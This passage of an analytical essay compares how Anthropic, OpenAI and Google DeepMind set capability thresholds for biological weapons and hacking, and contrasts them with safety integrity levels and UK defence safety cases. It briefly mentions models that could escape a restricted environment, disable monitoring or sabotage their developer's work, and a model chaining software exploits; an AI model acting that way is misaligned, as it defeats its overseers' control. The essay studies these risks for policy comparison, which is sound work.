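The last two statements are compatible because the system card covers one model and the amendment covers the company's overall progress. Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

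The policy allows this, since it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Zinner thinks there is a good reason for the rule, because much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators", and by the time faster progress shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is already finished. Acting on a forecast avoids that delay but makes the decision even harder to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The material it kept METR from publishing included forecasts for future models.

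Meeting the threshold had few automatic consequences. Under the July policy, Anthropic plans ambitious research on security, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment and better internal red-teaming of its safeguards. It must also get an outside review of any risk report that covers a model above the threshold and has significant redactions. It commits to delaying development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon build such a model. On 10 November the company was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination.

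A delay followed on 30 November. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports an announcement by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had put back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. It would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, and could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argued that developers needed to slow down enough to proceed safely.

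Amodei called the delay proactive and denied that a safety or security incident had prompted it. The timing suggests a connection with the threshold, and he used the same essay to propose limits on using AI to build its successors. But the company made a decision about its next model rather than simply carrying out a measure that its policy had already tied to the threshold.

### Reasons not to declare

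A developer that declares a threshold crossed may have to pay for expensive safeguards or delay a product, so it has a reason to interpret doubtful evidence in its own favour. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this incentive as one justification for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Under the old rules, crossing a higher threshold could have triggered very costly measures or even a pause.

This incentive can have an effect even if nobody falsifies a result. In the invented 27-fold case, a developer could truthfully report either that its best estimate was 1.5 and the model had not met the threshold, or that it could not rule out a doubling. If only the second report costs the company money, it will find the first more attractive.

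Safety engineers face a similar temptation, because an optimistic estimate of the hazard rate can lower a safety function's required integrity level and therefore its cost. But engineers can often check the estimate against records from similar plants, and IEC 61508 sets rules on the assessor's independence. An AI developer estimates its own rate of progress, has few comparable records and bears the consequences of its own verdict.

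Anthropic reduced the incentive by requiring less of itself when it declares that a model has met a threshold. It turned many of the most demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Its November declaration fits this reasoning, since the threshold it said it had met no longer brought an automatic pause. But a declaration now protects people less. GovAI's commentators worried that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, though on balance they preferred honesty about its constraints to promises it would not keep.

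It may also matter that Anthropic made the declaration in a prospectus. US securities law penalises companies that hide important risks from investors, so they have a reason to admit bad news there. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. If legal liability encouraged Anthropic to be candid, similar penalties for misleading safety reports might encourage candour in those reports too.

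Investors did not react badly to the later delay either. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, because prices move for many reasons and a six-week delay costs much less than an indefinite one. Still, it suggests that caution can cost developers less than they fear.

### The price of precaution

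The decision on Opus 4 suggests that a developer can avoid this problem by applying stronger safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous capability. It then does not need to prove that the model has crossed the threshold. This rule also weakens the incentive to leave the evidence vague, because uncertainty no longer delays the safeguards.

Deciding whether to take a precaution still requires a rough probability that the model is dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that safeguards cost 1 unit and that releasing a dangerous model without them would cause 20 units of expected harm. If the safeguards would prevent all the harm, they are worth applying when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 20. If the only effective measure is a long pause that costs 10 units, the chance has to exceed 1 in 2. The more a precaution costs, the more the decision depends on the measurement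 of danger that the developer hoped to avoid.

In May 2025 the drawbacks of acting early were moderate. The safeguards took effort to build, and filters that block dangerous questions in biology can also obstruct legitimate research, which is why Anthropic exempts some trusted users from them. But the safeguards were ready and the company's models were improving, so a false alarm would mostly have meant applying the safeguards a few months before a later model needed them. Anthropic argued at the time that starting early would let it improve its defences and reduce their effect on users.

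Precaution is harder to apply to the research threshold, because nobody has a complete set of safeguards for it. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models at this level against even well-resourced attackers, and limit what any malicious insider could do, even a chief executive. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite, considers the highest level of security on RAND's scale currently impossible. When the necessary safeguards do not exist, a cautious developer has to slow down or stop. Engineers reach a similar point at the top of the SIL scale, where they have to add an independent protection or change the plant.

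Smaller precautions at an earlier stage would be less burdensome. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding precautions attached. The margin these thresholds provide would have to widen as progress speeds up. With ninefold yearly growth, a developer uses up a sixfold margin in about ten months, but with 81-fold growth it takes only about five.

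Amodei's proposed waiting period would give developers more time to test new models. He suggests that they wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. At 81-fold yearly growth, the increase would be about 18% in 14 days and two- to threefold in 60 to 90 days. The shorter wait would give staff some time to examine a new model, but little protection if their tests take months. Someone would also have to decide when a model is "significantly more powerful" than the last one.

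## Do AI developers put the same capability in the same tier?

A model that helps a biology graduate make a known pathogen would probably reach a threshold at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the model could make the same pathogen by itself in an automated laboratory, it would meet OpenAI's highest threshold, which requires halting development, but only the lower of Anthropic's two. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. The companies disagree for much the same reason that standards give the same safety function different levels. Each author chose which facts about the danger to count.

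### Thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic's current policy (July 2026) and OpenAI's (April 2025) each set two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

| Threshold | User | Help that counts | Baseline | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate STEM degree | Significant help to make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | None stated | ASL-3 protections |
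| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Doing the work of a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit | The best AI models of 2023 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses |
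| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enabling the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or making a regulated or new agent with no human involvement | None stated | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |

The two lower thresholds are similar, and neither policy gives a number for deciding whether the help Claude Opus 4 gave people in planning a weapon was "significant" or "meaningful".

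The upper thresholds differ more. Under Anthropic's, last revised in May 2026, a model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred specialists, and the weapon must threaten consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. OpenAI uses the most dangerous category of biological agents on the US Centers for Disease Control's list as its comparison. The responses also differ widely. Anthropic would extend its existing protections, and it only recommends its stricter measures for the industry.

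Google DeepMind starts from the harm and has one critical level for weapons, where its rivals have two thresholds. But Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

The policies do not cover the same weapons. Google DeepMind groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. OpenAI moved radiological and nuclear weapons to a list of research topics in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. Anthropic's older thresholds included both types, but its current ones name only chemical and biological weapons.

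### One ability under each policy

Suppose tests show that a model gives substantial help to people with an undergraduate science degree who want to make and release a known pathogen that could kill thousands. OpenAI would have to classify this model twice, because the company wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet European and Californian rules.

| Policy | Tier | Consequence |
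|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel weapons | Conversation filters, access controls, continual testing and security measures |
| OpenAI, own policy | High | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, legal framework | Tier 2 | No release unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind | Critical level, if the help is enough to cause severe harm | Security level 2+, safeguards that staff design and test, and a safety case |

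All three companies would restrict the model, but they would protect it against different kinds of thieves. Google DeepMind's level 2+ is meant to stop insiders. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, arguing that novices were more likely to get at an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft. It now recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft" at this threshold. Anthropic's 2025 argument is reasonable for attacks by many novices, but it is weaker if one stolen copy ends up on the internet.

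If the case changes slightly, a model could reach one developer's tier without clearly reaching the other's. If the model helps people to make the pathogen but not to release it, it still meets OpenAI's wording, which requires only that they can "create" a threat, but not Anthropic's, which also requires help with deployment. If the model helps biology graduates but not physics graduates, it meets OpenAI's test of a "relevant" background, but Anthropic's assessors would have to decide whether helping some STEM graduates is enough.

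The documents also differ in the scale of harm they cover. A weapon that could kill 200 people might not count as catastrophic for Anthropic, which reserves the word for the most severe harms, such as the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's High threshold doesn't specify a death toll, but its policy as a whole is about harms that kill or gravely injure thousands. In the legal framework, OpenAI includes any incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A weapon that could kill 200 people is therefore well within the scope of the legal framework but arguably outside that of the policy, although both documents describe the capability in nearly identical words.

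The choice of baseline can change a model's tier even when everybody agrees on the test results. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 graduates try to make the weapon. Ten would succeed with the tools of 2021, 30 with the AI models that other companies already offer, and 40 with the new model. The new model quadruples the number of successes relative to OpenAI's 2021 baseline, but increases it by only a third relative to what is available today. A fixed date prevents a model from dropping a tier merely because rivals have released similar ones. Anthropic states no baseline for its lower threshold, so its assessors could defend either figure, though in the Opus 4 trial they compared the model with the internet alone.

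The two developers' tiers differ most when the model needs no user. If a model connected to laboratory equipment made a known, regulated pathogen from start to finish, it would be Critical at OpenAI. Under Anthropic's wording, it would be at the lower threshold, where the existing protections would suffice, because the pathogen is not novel. A model this capable might well meet another Anthropic threshold for reasons other than its laboratory work.

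### Hacking

OpenAI rates a model High for hacking if it removes bottlenecks that now limit attackers, which it can do by running whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable software flaws. It rates a model Critical if the model finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. Google DeepMind also has a critical level for cyber attacks.

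Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for weapons, one for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. Earlier versions also mentioned cyber operations, but Anthropic removed this in version 3.0. If a model could break into an ordinary company's network from start to finish, OpenAI would have to secure the model, guard against misuse before releasing it, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside OpenAI. Anthropic's policy requires no safeguards for that ability.

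Anthropic may still have safeguards against hacking, since it says that the policy covers only catastrophic risks and that its usage rules deal with others. One could argue that most cyber attacks, however costly, fall short of a global catastrophe. But OpenAI argues that hacking ability affects every other risk, because a model that can break out of its restricted environment or disable monitoring could undermine the company's ability to control them. Anthropic's misalignment threshold partly addresses this, since it covers models that could sabotage the company's work, but it does not cover a criminal who uses the model against somebody else.

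### How the companies graded their models

OpenAI released its first model with a High grade for hacking in February 2026. It later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same grade, and in September it rated Astra its first Critical model. METR's hardest tasks could not fully measure the software skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5, but that model has no hacking tier because Anthropic's policy doesn't contain one. These ratings therefore don't show whether Astra or Mythos 5 is better at hacking.

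Even a detailed threshold leaves room for judgement. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that, in expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It also found several flaws in an operating system and used them to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary account. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and to flaws "of all severity levels", so a less cautious assessor could have decided that one browser and one operating system were not enough and kept the model at High.

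The grade changed the safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round its hacking restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters apply to requests that the model doesn't refuse. At first, OpenAI also let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

For biological weapons, a company may give a model a grade without having found the ability that the grade represents. According to OpenAI's legal framework, the company has treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Two models with the same grade may therefore differ greatly in what they can do, because one developer had better evidence or was more willing to rely on it.

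Different grades may reflect differences between the models, the policies, or both. To find out which, an outside assessor would have to grade the same model under each policy. Researchers have made a similar comparison for machinery, having people rate the same hazards under two standards.

### Scoring the policies

The widest comparison so far covers companies' policies rather than their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, covering how they identify, analyse and reduce risk and who is responsible for doing so. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

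Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a hypothetical company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

Companies could gain most by copying each other on governance. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Copying would help least with risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk to accept. Every company scored below 25% on that question, and Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Most companies also scored near zero on plans to look for dangers not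 yet identified, and safeguards against losing control of a model were mostly descriptions of open research.

The scorers have a stake in the method. They did the work at SaferAI, which had already published ratings of AI developers, and took their criteria from a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. That framework calls for a maximum acceptable risk, expressed as a probability and a severity. A developer that thinks such numbers are unreliable will score badly however careful it is, while one that adopts the framework will score well almost automatically.

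A low score is therefore evidence that a company falls short of one particular ideal, not that it is dangerous. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored written commitments, which may differ from practice, and that they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. They published their quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company can point to the exact entry it disputes. The ranking is also dated, since Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later.

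The finding on vagueness depends less on the benchmark. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development. Readers cannot predict from this wording what a company will do, whatever theory of risk management they prefer.

### Reasons to tolerate the differences

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for these policies, because the field has only a few years of practice, while aviation and nuclear power have had decades. Inexperience is a better excuse for a rough first draft than for a gap like the one on hacking, which appeared when Anthropic removed something from an earlier version of its policy.

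Companies also face different risks, which is a reason for them to use different safeguards. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot filter conversations afterwards, and one that serves a few vetted customers may need fewer filters than one with millions of anonymous users. But these differences do not explain why the companies describe the capability differently, because the help a model can give a biology graduate does not depend on who sells it.

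A better defence is that variety lets companies learn from each other. The peer ceiling supports this, because an imaginary company that combined the best existing practices could score three times the median only if different companies had worked out different parts. But the same figure suggests that companies have been slow to learn from each other. Learning also requires a way to tell which practice worked better, which is hard when companies use different thresholds and tests. Anthropic concedes as much about its own approach, writing that one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

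### Laws and shared standards

So far, the law has mostly standardised the duty to publish a policy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on this duty in bills from California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, but they write the tiers themselves.

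OpenAI's legal framework shows that this need not change much. Its Tiers 2 and 3 for biological weapons and hacking repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The rules did widen the range of risks covered. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own policy, but the legal framework has a section on harmful manipulation. That section has no tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory.

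Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The arrangement also rewards vagueness, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to use "appropriate" filters than a promise to block 99% of dangerous requests.

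The law's supporters see it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early but leave people exposed if they wait. California responds by letting the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence, which public bodies verify. The report treats the level of detail in company frameworks as an open choice that will shape how California manages risk for years. Some of its contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state's Office of Emergency Services.

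Moses (2026) reports in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California has created a voluntary scheme for accredited auditors and a register of them that starts in 2029, but no law requires developers to be audited or sets a standard that models must meet before release. In September the governor ordered officials to draft recommendations on mandatory verification. His office announced the next steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

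The companies have begun to ask for common rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, concedes on OpenAI's behalf that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules". He calls for mandatory national requirements based on capabilities, and for shared criteria for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published twelve days later, also calls for common measurements and a common way to report incidents. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains OpenAI's support for Appia, a body that will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check.

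OpenAI has a commercial interest in a common rule, because the rule would also bind its competitors. Lehane wants the requirements to apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable models, which would exempt small firms but not OpenAI. Anthropic similarly says in its policy that third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough, and that countries should harmonise their standards of evidence.

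### What a common scale would change

Common thresholds would let a regulator compare developers' models and would prevent any company from leaving out hacking. But somebody would have to choose the thresholds, and nothing in the existing policies shows which are right. No company has derived the undergraduate-degree threshold from a tolerable number of attacks. If a committee adopted OpenAI's wording, every developer would have to stop at the automated laboratory, while under Anthropic's wording none would. Agreement would not show that either choice was correct, and a mistake in the common text would affect every company at once, just as a fault in a program that runs on both shutdown channels affects both. At present, a developer with a stricter threshold at least gives outsiders a reason to question the others.

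Common measurements would avoid much of this difficulty, because nobody would have to agree on the tiers first. In the invented trial with 1,000 graduates, a developer could publish all three results: 10 successes with the tools of 2021, 30 with the other models on the market and 40 with the new one. Anyone could then apply OpenAI's baseline, or a different one, and see whether the grade changed. A regulator could also see how many models would change grade if it moved the threshold, which nobody can work out from the grades alone.

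The measurements would need constant updating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Later models' training data will include those flaws too. A body that revised its texts as slowly as the IEC could not keep a list of tests current, but it could set rules for how developers build new tests and who checks them.

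## What happens when a field gives up fixed levels?

The UK Ministry of Defence removed safety integrity levels from the mandatory part of its main safety standard in 2004 and relied on safety cases instead. About ten years later it brought back a separate standard for software, and its current guidance lets contractors use the levels in IEC 61508. Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026, when it stopped attaching fixed lists of safeguards to future tiers and began calling for written arguments.

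### Why integrity levels survive

Redmill regards a SIL as convenient shorthand that a failure rate could replace. But in 2000 he thought it was too late to ignore the levels, because the standards promoted them and engineers already used them.

Ladkin, a harsher critic, reached much the same conclusion in 2013. He expected any campaign to remove SILs to fail, because people use them for so many purposes that IEC 61508 did not foresee. The European railways' common scheme for managing risk, for example, adopted the levels for its risk matrices but gave them different boundaries. Ladkin also thought removing SILs could do harm, because they at least show how critical each component is.

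The best reason to keep the levels is that they match effort to risk. Engineers surveyed by Malm and colleagues estimated that SIL 2 costs about 80% more than SIL 1. At that rate, a company that built 50 SIL 1 functions to SIL 2 rules would spend enough extra to build another 40 at SIL 1. Avoiding this waste requires only a rough ranking of the functions, not an accurate failure rate for each. Ladkin and Thomas object that good software methods belong in every system, which weakens the argument for grading those methods. The argument still holds for redundant hardware and independent assessment, which cost money each time they are used.

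Levels also give buyers and suppliers a standard way to state requirements. A company that makes pressure sensors has to design them before it knows who will buy them, and it can use "SIL 2" as a target. A buyer who names a level can expect all the bidders to price roughly the same work. For simple hardware, a failure rate would serve nearly as well. But nobody can measure software's failure rate in advance, so the parties have to agree on the work itself, and by naming a level they avoid negotiating every review and test.

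### Choosing a level before the design

A level also constrains designers from the start, which Redmill counts as an advantage. In the UK, however, this creates a legal difficulty, because employers must reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Redmill points out that nobody knows what is reasonably practicable until engineers have compared designs and priced them. But under IEC 61508, the developer calculates the level from the tolerable risk while still writing the requirements. Designers who work only to that level have in effect decided how much risk to leave before anyone can apply the legal test.

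The two can lead to different designs for the pressure vessel. Its shutdown function may fail on 5 demands in 10,000, which is SIL 3. With one demand every ten years, the expected number of bursts over a 20-year plant life is 0.001. An engineer might then find a second shutdown channel for £50,000 that cuts the failure probability to a tenth, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is in the SIL 4 band. It would prevent 0.0009 expected bursts. If a burst would do £100 million of harm, that reduction is worth £90,000. The channel costs less than the harm it prevents, so ALARP requires it even though the function already meets its target.

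Redmill considered calculating the level from the ALARP risk instead, but then the level would not exist until the design stage and could not guide the early design. He also asked whether a level should change when technology gets cheaper, because ALARP requires the owner of a risk to keep reviewing it. He called for research on how safety integrity levels and ALARP fit together.

A supporter of levels could reply that a SIL is only a minimum, so the designers have to meet SIL 3 and then add whatever else is reasonably practicable. This satisfies the law, but it reopens a decision that the contract may already have fixed, and late changes are expensive.

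Levels can also help to show that a risk is ALARP. The Ministry of Defence cites guidance from the Health and Safety Executive that separates three cases. If a risk is broadly acceptable, following current standards and good practice can be enough. If it is higher but still tolerable, the owner must also add measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If it is intolerable, the owner must reduce it whatever the cost. Following the rules for a SIL therefore gives a developer some of the evidence needed in the first two cases, but in the second the developer must still look for further improvements.

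### What Defence Standard 00-56 dropped

The 1996 issue of Defence Standard 00-56 had its own SILs, based mainly on the severity of the possible accident. Each level indicated how much protection a function needed against systematic failure and determined which design rules and techniques applied. The ministry's software standard, 00-55, used the same levels.

Issue 3 of the UK Ministry of Defence's standard 00-56, dated 2004, removed SILs from the mandatory part. Inge (2013), in *SIL ratings to be scrapped?*, described the change to a system safety mailing list after a rumour that SILs would soon disappear everywhere. Inge, who worked at the ministry, believed it had wanted the flexibility to state what it needed to meet its duty of care and let suppliers propose whichever modern standard suited the project, such as IEC 61508, DO-178C or ISO 26262. The ministry's own levels had also caused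 confusion because they differed from those in other standards. John Spriggs, who worked in air traffic control, replied that he had seen this cause problems on more than one project.

Neither reason was the critics' main objection, which was that levels imply failure rates nobody can verify. The ministry also kept more of the idea than the rumour suggested. According to Inge, the guidance that accompanied Issue 3 still allowed suppliers to use a SIL scheme where it was suitable. In the same exchange, an engineer at BAE Systems reported that ministry projects were replacing SILs with "safety integrity requirements" graded high, medium or low. If he was right, some projects had replaced one scale with another. French defence companies, by contrast, were writing IEC 61508 into their requirements, even for upgrades to old equipment.

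The ministry replaced mandatory processes with a required safety case, which had to contain explicit arguments and compelling evidence. Hamilton thought this especially useful for systems that contain off-the-shelf components. A supplier can't apply the prescribed methods to a product that another company has already finished, but it can test the product, study its record and argue from the results. Hamilton also expected suppliers and buyers to need new skills to write and judge such arguments.

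It proved difficult to judge whether the evidence was sufficient for the level of safety required. *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, a conference paper on the next issue, calls this one of the "most subtle questions". Under the 1996 rules, an assessor could at least check whether the supplier had used the listed techniques, but the new rules required the assessor to decide whether particular tests and analyses supported a particular claim.

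### What came back

The lack of detail caused the most trouble for software. The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005, and people expected 00-56 to provide guidance on software instead. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) reports that this guidance "proved elusive" despite several attempts to write it. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* (Menon, Hawkins and colleagues) presented a "Standard of Best Practice" to help suppliers comply with the 2007 issue of 00-56. The obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The ministry decided to reissue it because it needed clarity and consistency when buying software. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, dates the new version to December 2014.

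The new 00-55 did not restore the old levels. It sets five objectives for software and programmable hardware, according to DE&S's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the ministry's procurement organisation. Suppliers must define safety requirements that address the software's part in each hazard, preserve them as they break the design into smaller pieces, and show that the finished product meets them. They must also find and deal with unintended behaviour. Fifth, confidence that these four objectives are met must be in proportion to the software's contribution to the risk.

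That last objective is the principle behind integrity levels, without the numbers. Suppliers normally meet the objectives by following a civil standard. The bulletin's examples include DO-178 and IEC 61508, which both have levels. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military flying, judged that the two defence standards together now provide "a clear requirement" for safety-related software and electronics (MAA, 2015).

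The Ministry of Defence's current guidance, from October 2023, explains how contractors can use IEC 61508. They may set SILs by combining the standard's numerical method with its ALARP method. The ministry considers risk graphs, severity matrices and layer-of-protection analysis unlikely to be suitable except for simple, well-understood, low-risk systems. It also requires a safety case, although IEC 61508 does not explicitly require one. Where a civil standard does not cover a military risk, the guidance suggests raising the integrity level within that standard as one remedy.

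British defence therefore still uses levels, but as one kind of evidence within a larger argument. The ministry expects the safety case to explain why a design standard is adequate, so, at least on paper, suppliers cannot simply infer a SIL failure rate from having followed a SIL process. This arrangement does not provide the missing failure rate. The 2023 revision also changed every "should" in the main requirements to "shall", to avoid commercial ambiguity. Even a standard that lets suppliers choose their methods needs some fixed wording that both sides of a contract can rely on.

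### Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009, called the fire "an accident waiting to happen" in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013).

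The Nimrod already had a safety case, which took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to passages of the Haddon-Cave Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Review concludes, in a passage in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise.

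Haddon-Cave (2017) later described this as "paper safety". He criticised safety cases that were too long and obscure, assumed from the outset that the system was safe, and left out the people who operated it. He also listed faults that closely resemble the complaints about SILs, such as audits that looked only at process. A supplier can still treat a required argument as another form to fill in.

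The Nimrod safety case is weak evidence against the 2004 reform, because work on it began in April 2001 and ended in March 2005, only two months after the new issue of 00-56 came out. It is stronger evidence against relying on safety cases in general, because the aircraft's owner accepted it even though it missed the main danger.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to direct attention to what might go wrong. In a speech at the *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, he said that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later reviewed risk cases and rejected them. The ministry's 2023 guidance still uses "safety case", but it also reflects some of Haddon-Cave's concern by defining "counter-evidence" as evidence that could refute a safety claim.

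Feakins and colleagues worry that AI developers could repeat the mistake. They cite Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that writing safety cases makes people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a good safety case means doing this throughout development. In their view, a safety case becomes paper safety when the argument is separate from the work of finding and reducing risks. They point to one published template for AI that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough.

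### Little evidence either way

Nobody has shown convincingly whether safety cases prevent more or fewer accidents than fixed levels do. Wilkinson explains in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply to a critique by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that major accidents are rare and have many causes, so the effect of safety cases is hard to isolate. He runs a risk consultancy and defends the British system, but his point applies equally to evidence in its favour.

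For example, an industry might have one major accident every ten years on average, and safety cases might halve that rate. Over 20 years, it would average one accident instead of two. But even if safety cases had no effect, the industry would have about a 41% chance of having at most one accident in that time. A regulator comparing the two decades before the reform with the two decades after it would learn very little about whether the reform worked.

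Graydon and Holloway, two researchers at NASA, raised the same problem for software standards in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015). They argued that little was known about whether such standards work, so relying on one is an experiment, and an unplanned one if nobody collects data on the results. Their point applies to both forms of 00-56. The ministry's reasons for changing the standard in 2004 and again in 2014 concerned flexibility, confusion and contracts, and the sources that describe the changes do not compare accident rates.

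### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic gave up its levels in stages. In October 2024 it replaced many of the prescribed ASL-3 measures with required outcomes. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the escalating tiers altogether. GovAI notes that Anthropic had never clearly defined the standards for ASL-4, one of the tiers it removed.

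Version 3.4, which was still current in early December 2026, explains the reasons in a short appendix. Anthropic found that a specific list of controls for future capability levels was "overly rigid". It now prefers to say what kind of argument a developer should make and which attackers the argument should cover. This resembles Redmill's point about ALARP. A company that writes the ASL-4 safeguards years in advance has to choose them before it knows what the model can do or which defences will be practicable. Anthropic still uses "ASL" for existing safeguards, which do not have this problem.

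The other reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one paused to build safeguards while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

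The argument is plausible, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling its products. It holds only if the paused developer is safer than those that overtake it and the benefits of its research outweigh the danger of its models. Anthropic gives no estimate of either. Its old policy had an exception for cases where rivals had weaker safeguards, although the company described the policy as a promise to reduce risk whatever its competitors did. GovAI therefore concludes that the commitments had always been conditional in principle.

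#### Arguments, reports and a roadmap

One of the three things that replaced the tiers is the set of "strong arguments" that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry and expects to be able to make itself for the less advanced thresholds. Some firm commitments remain, chiefly to keep safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3.

The second is a Risk Report every three to six months, which must also record where Anthropic's practice has departed from the previous report. The third is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to lower them simply because it failed to reach them.

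An appendix adds promises that depend on what competitors do. Two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
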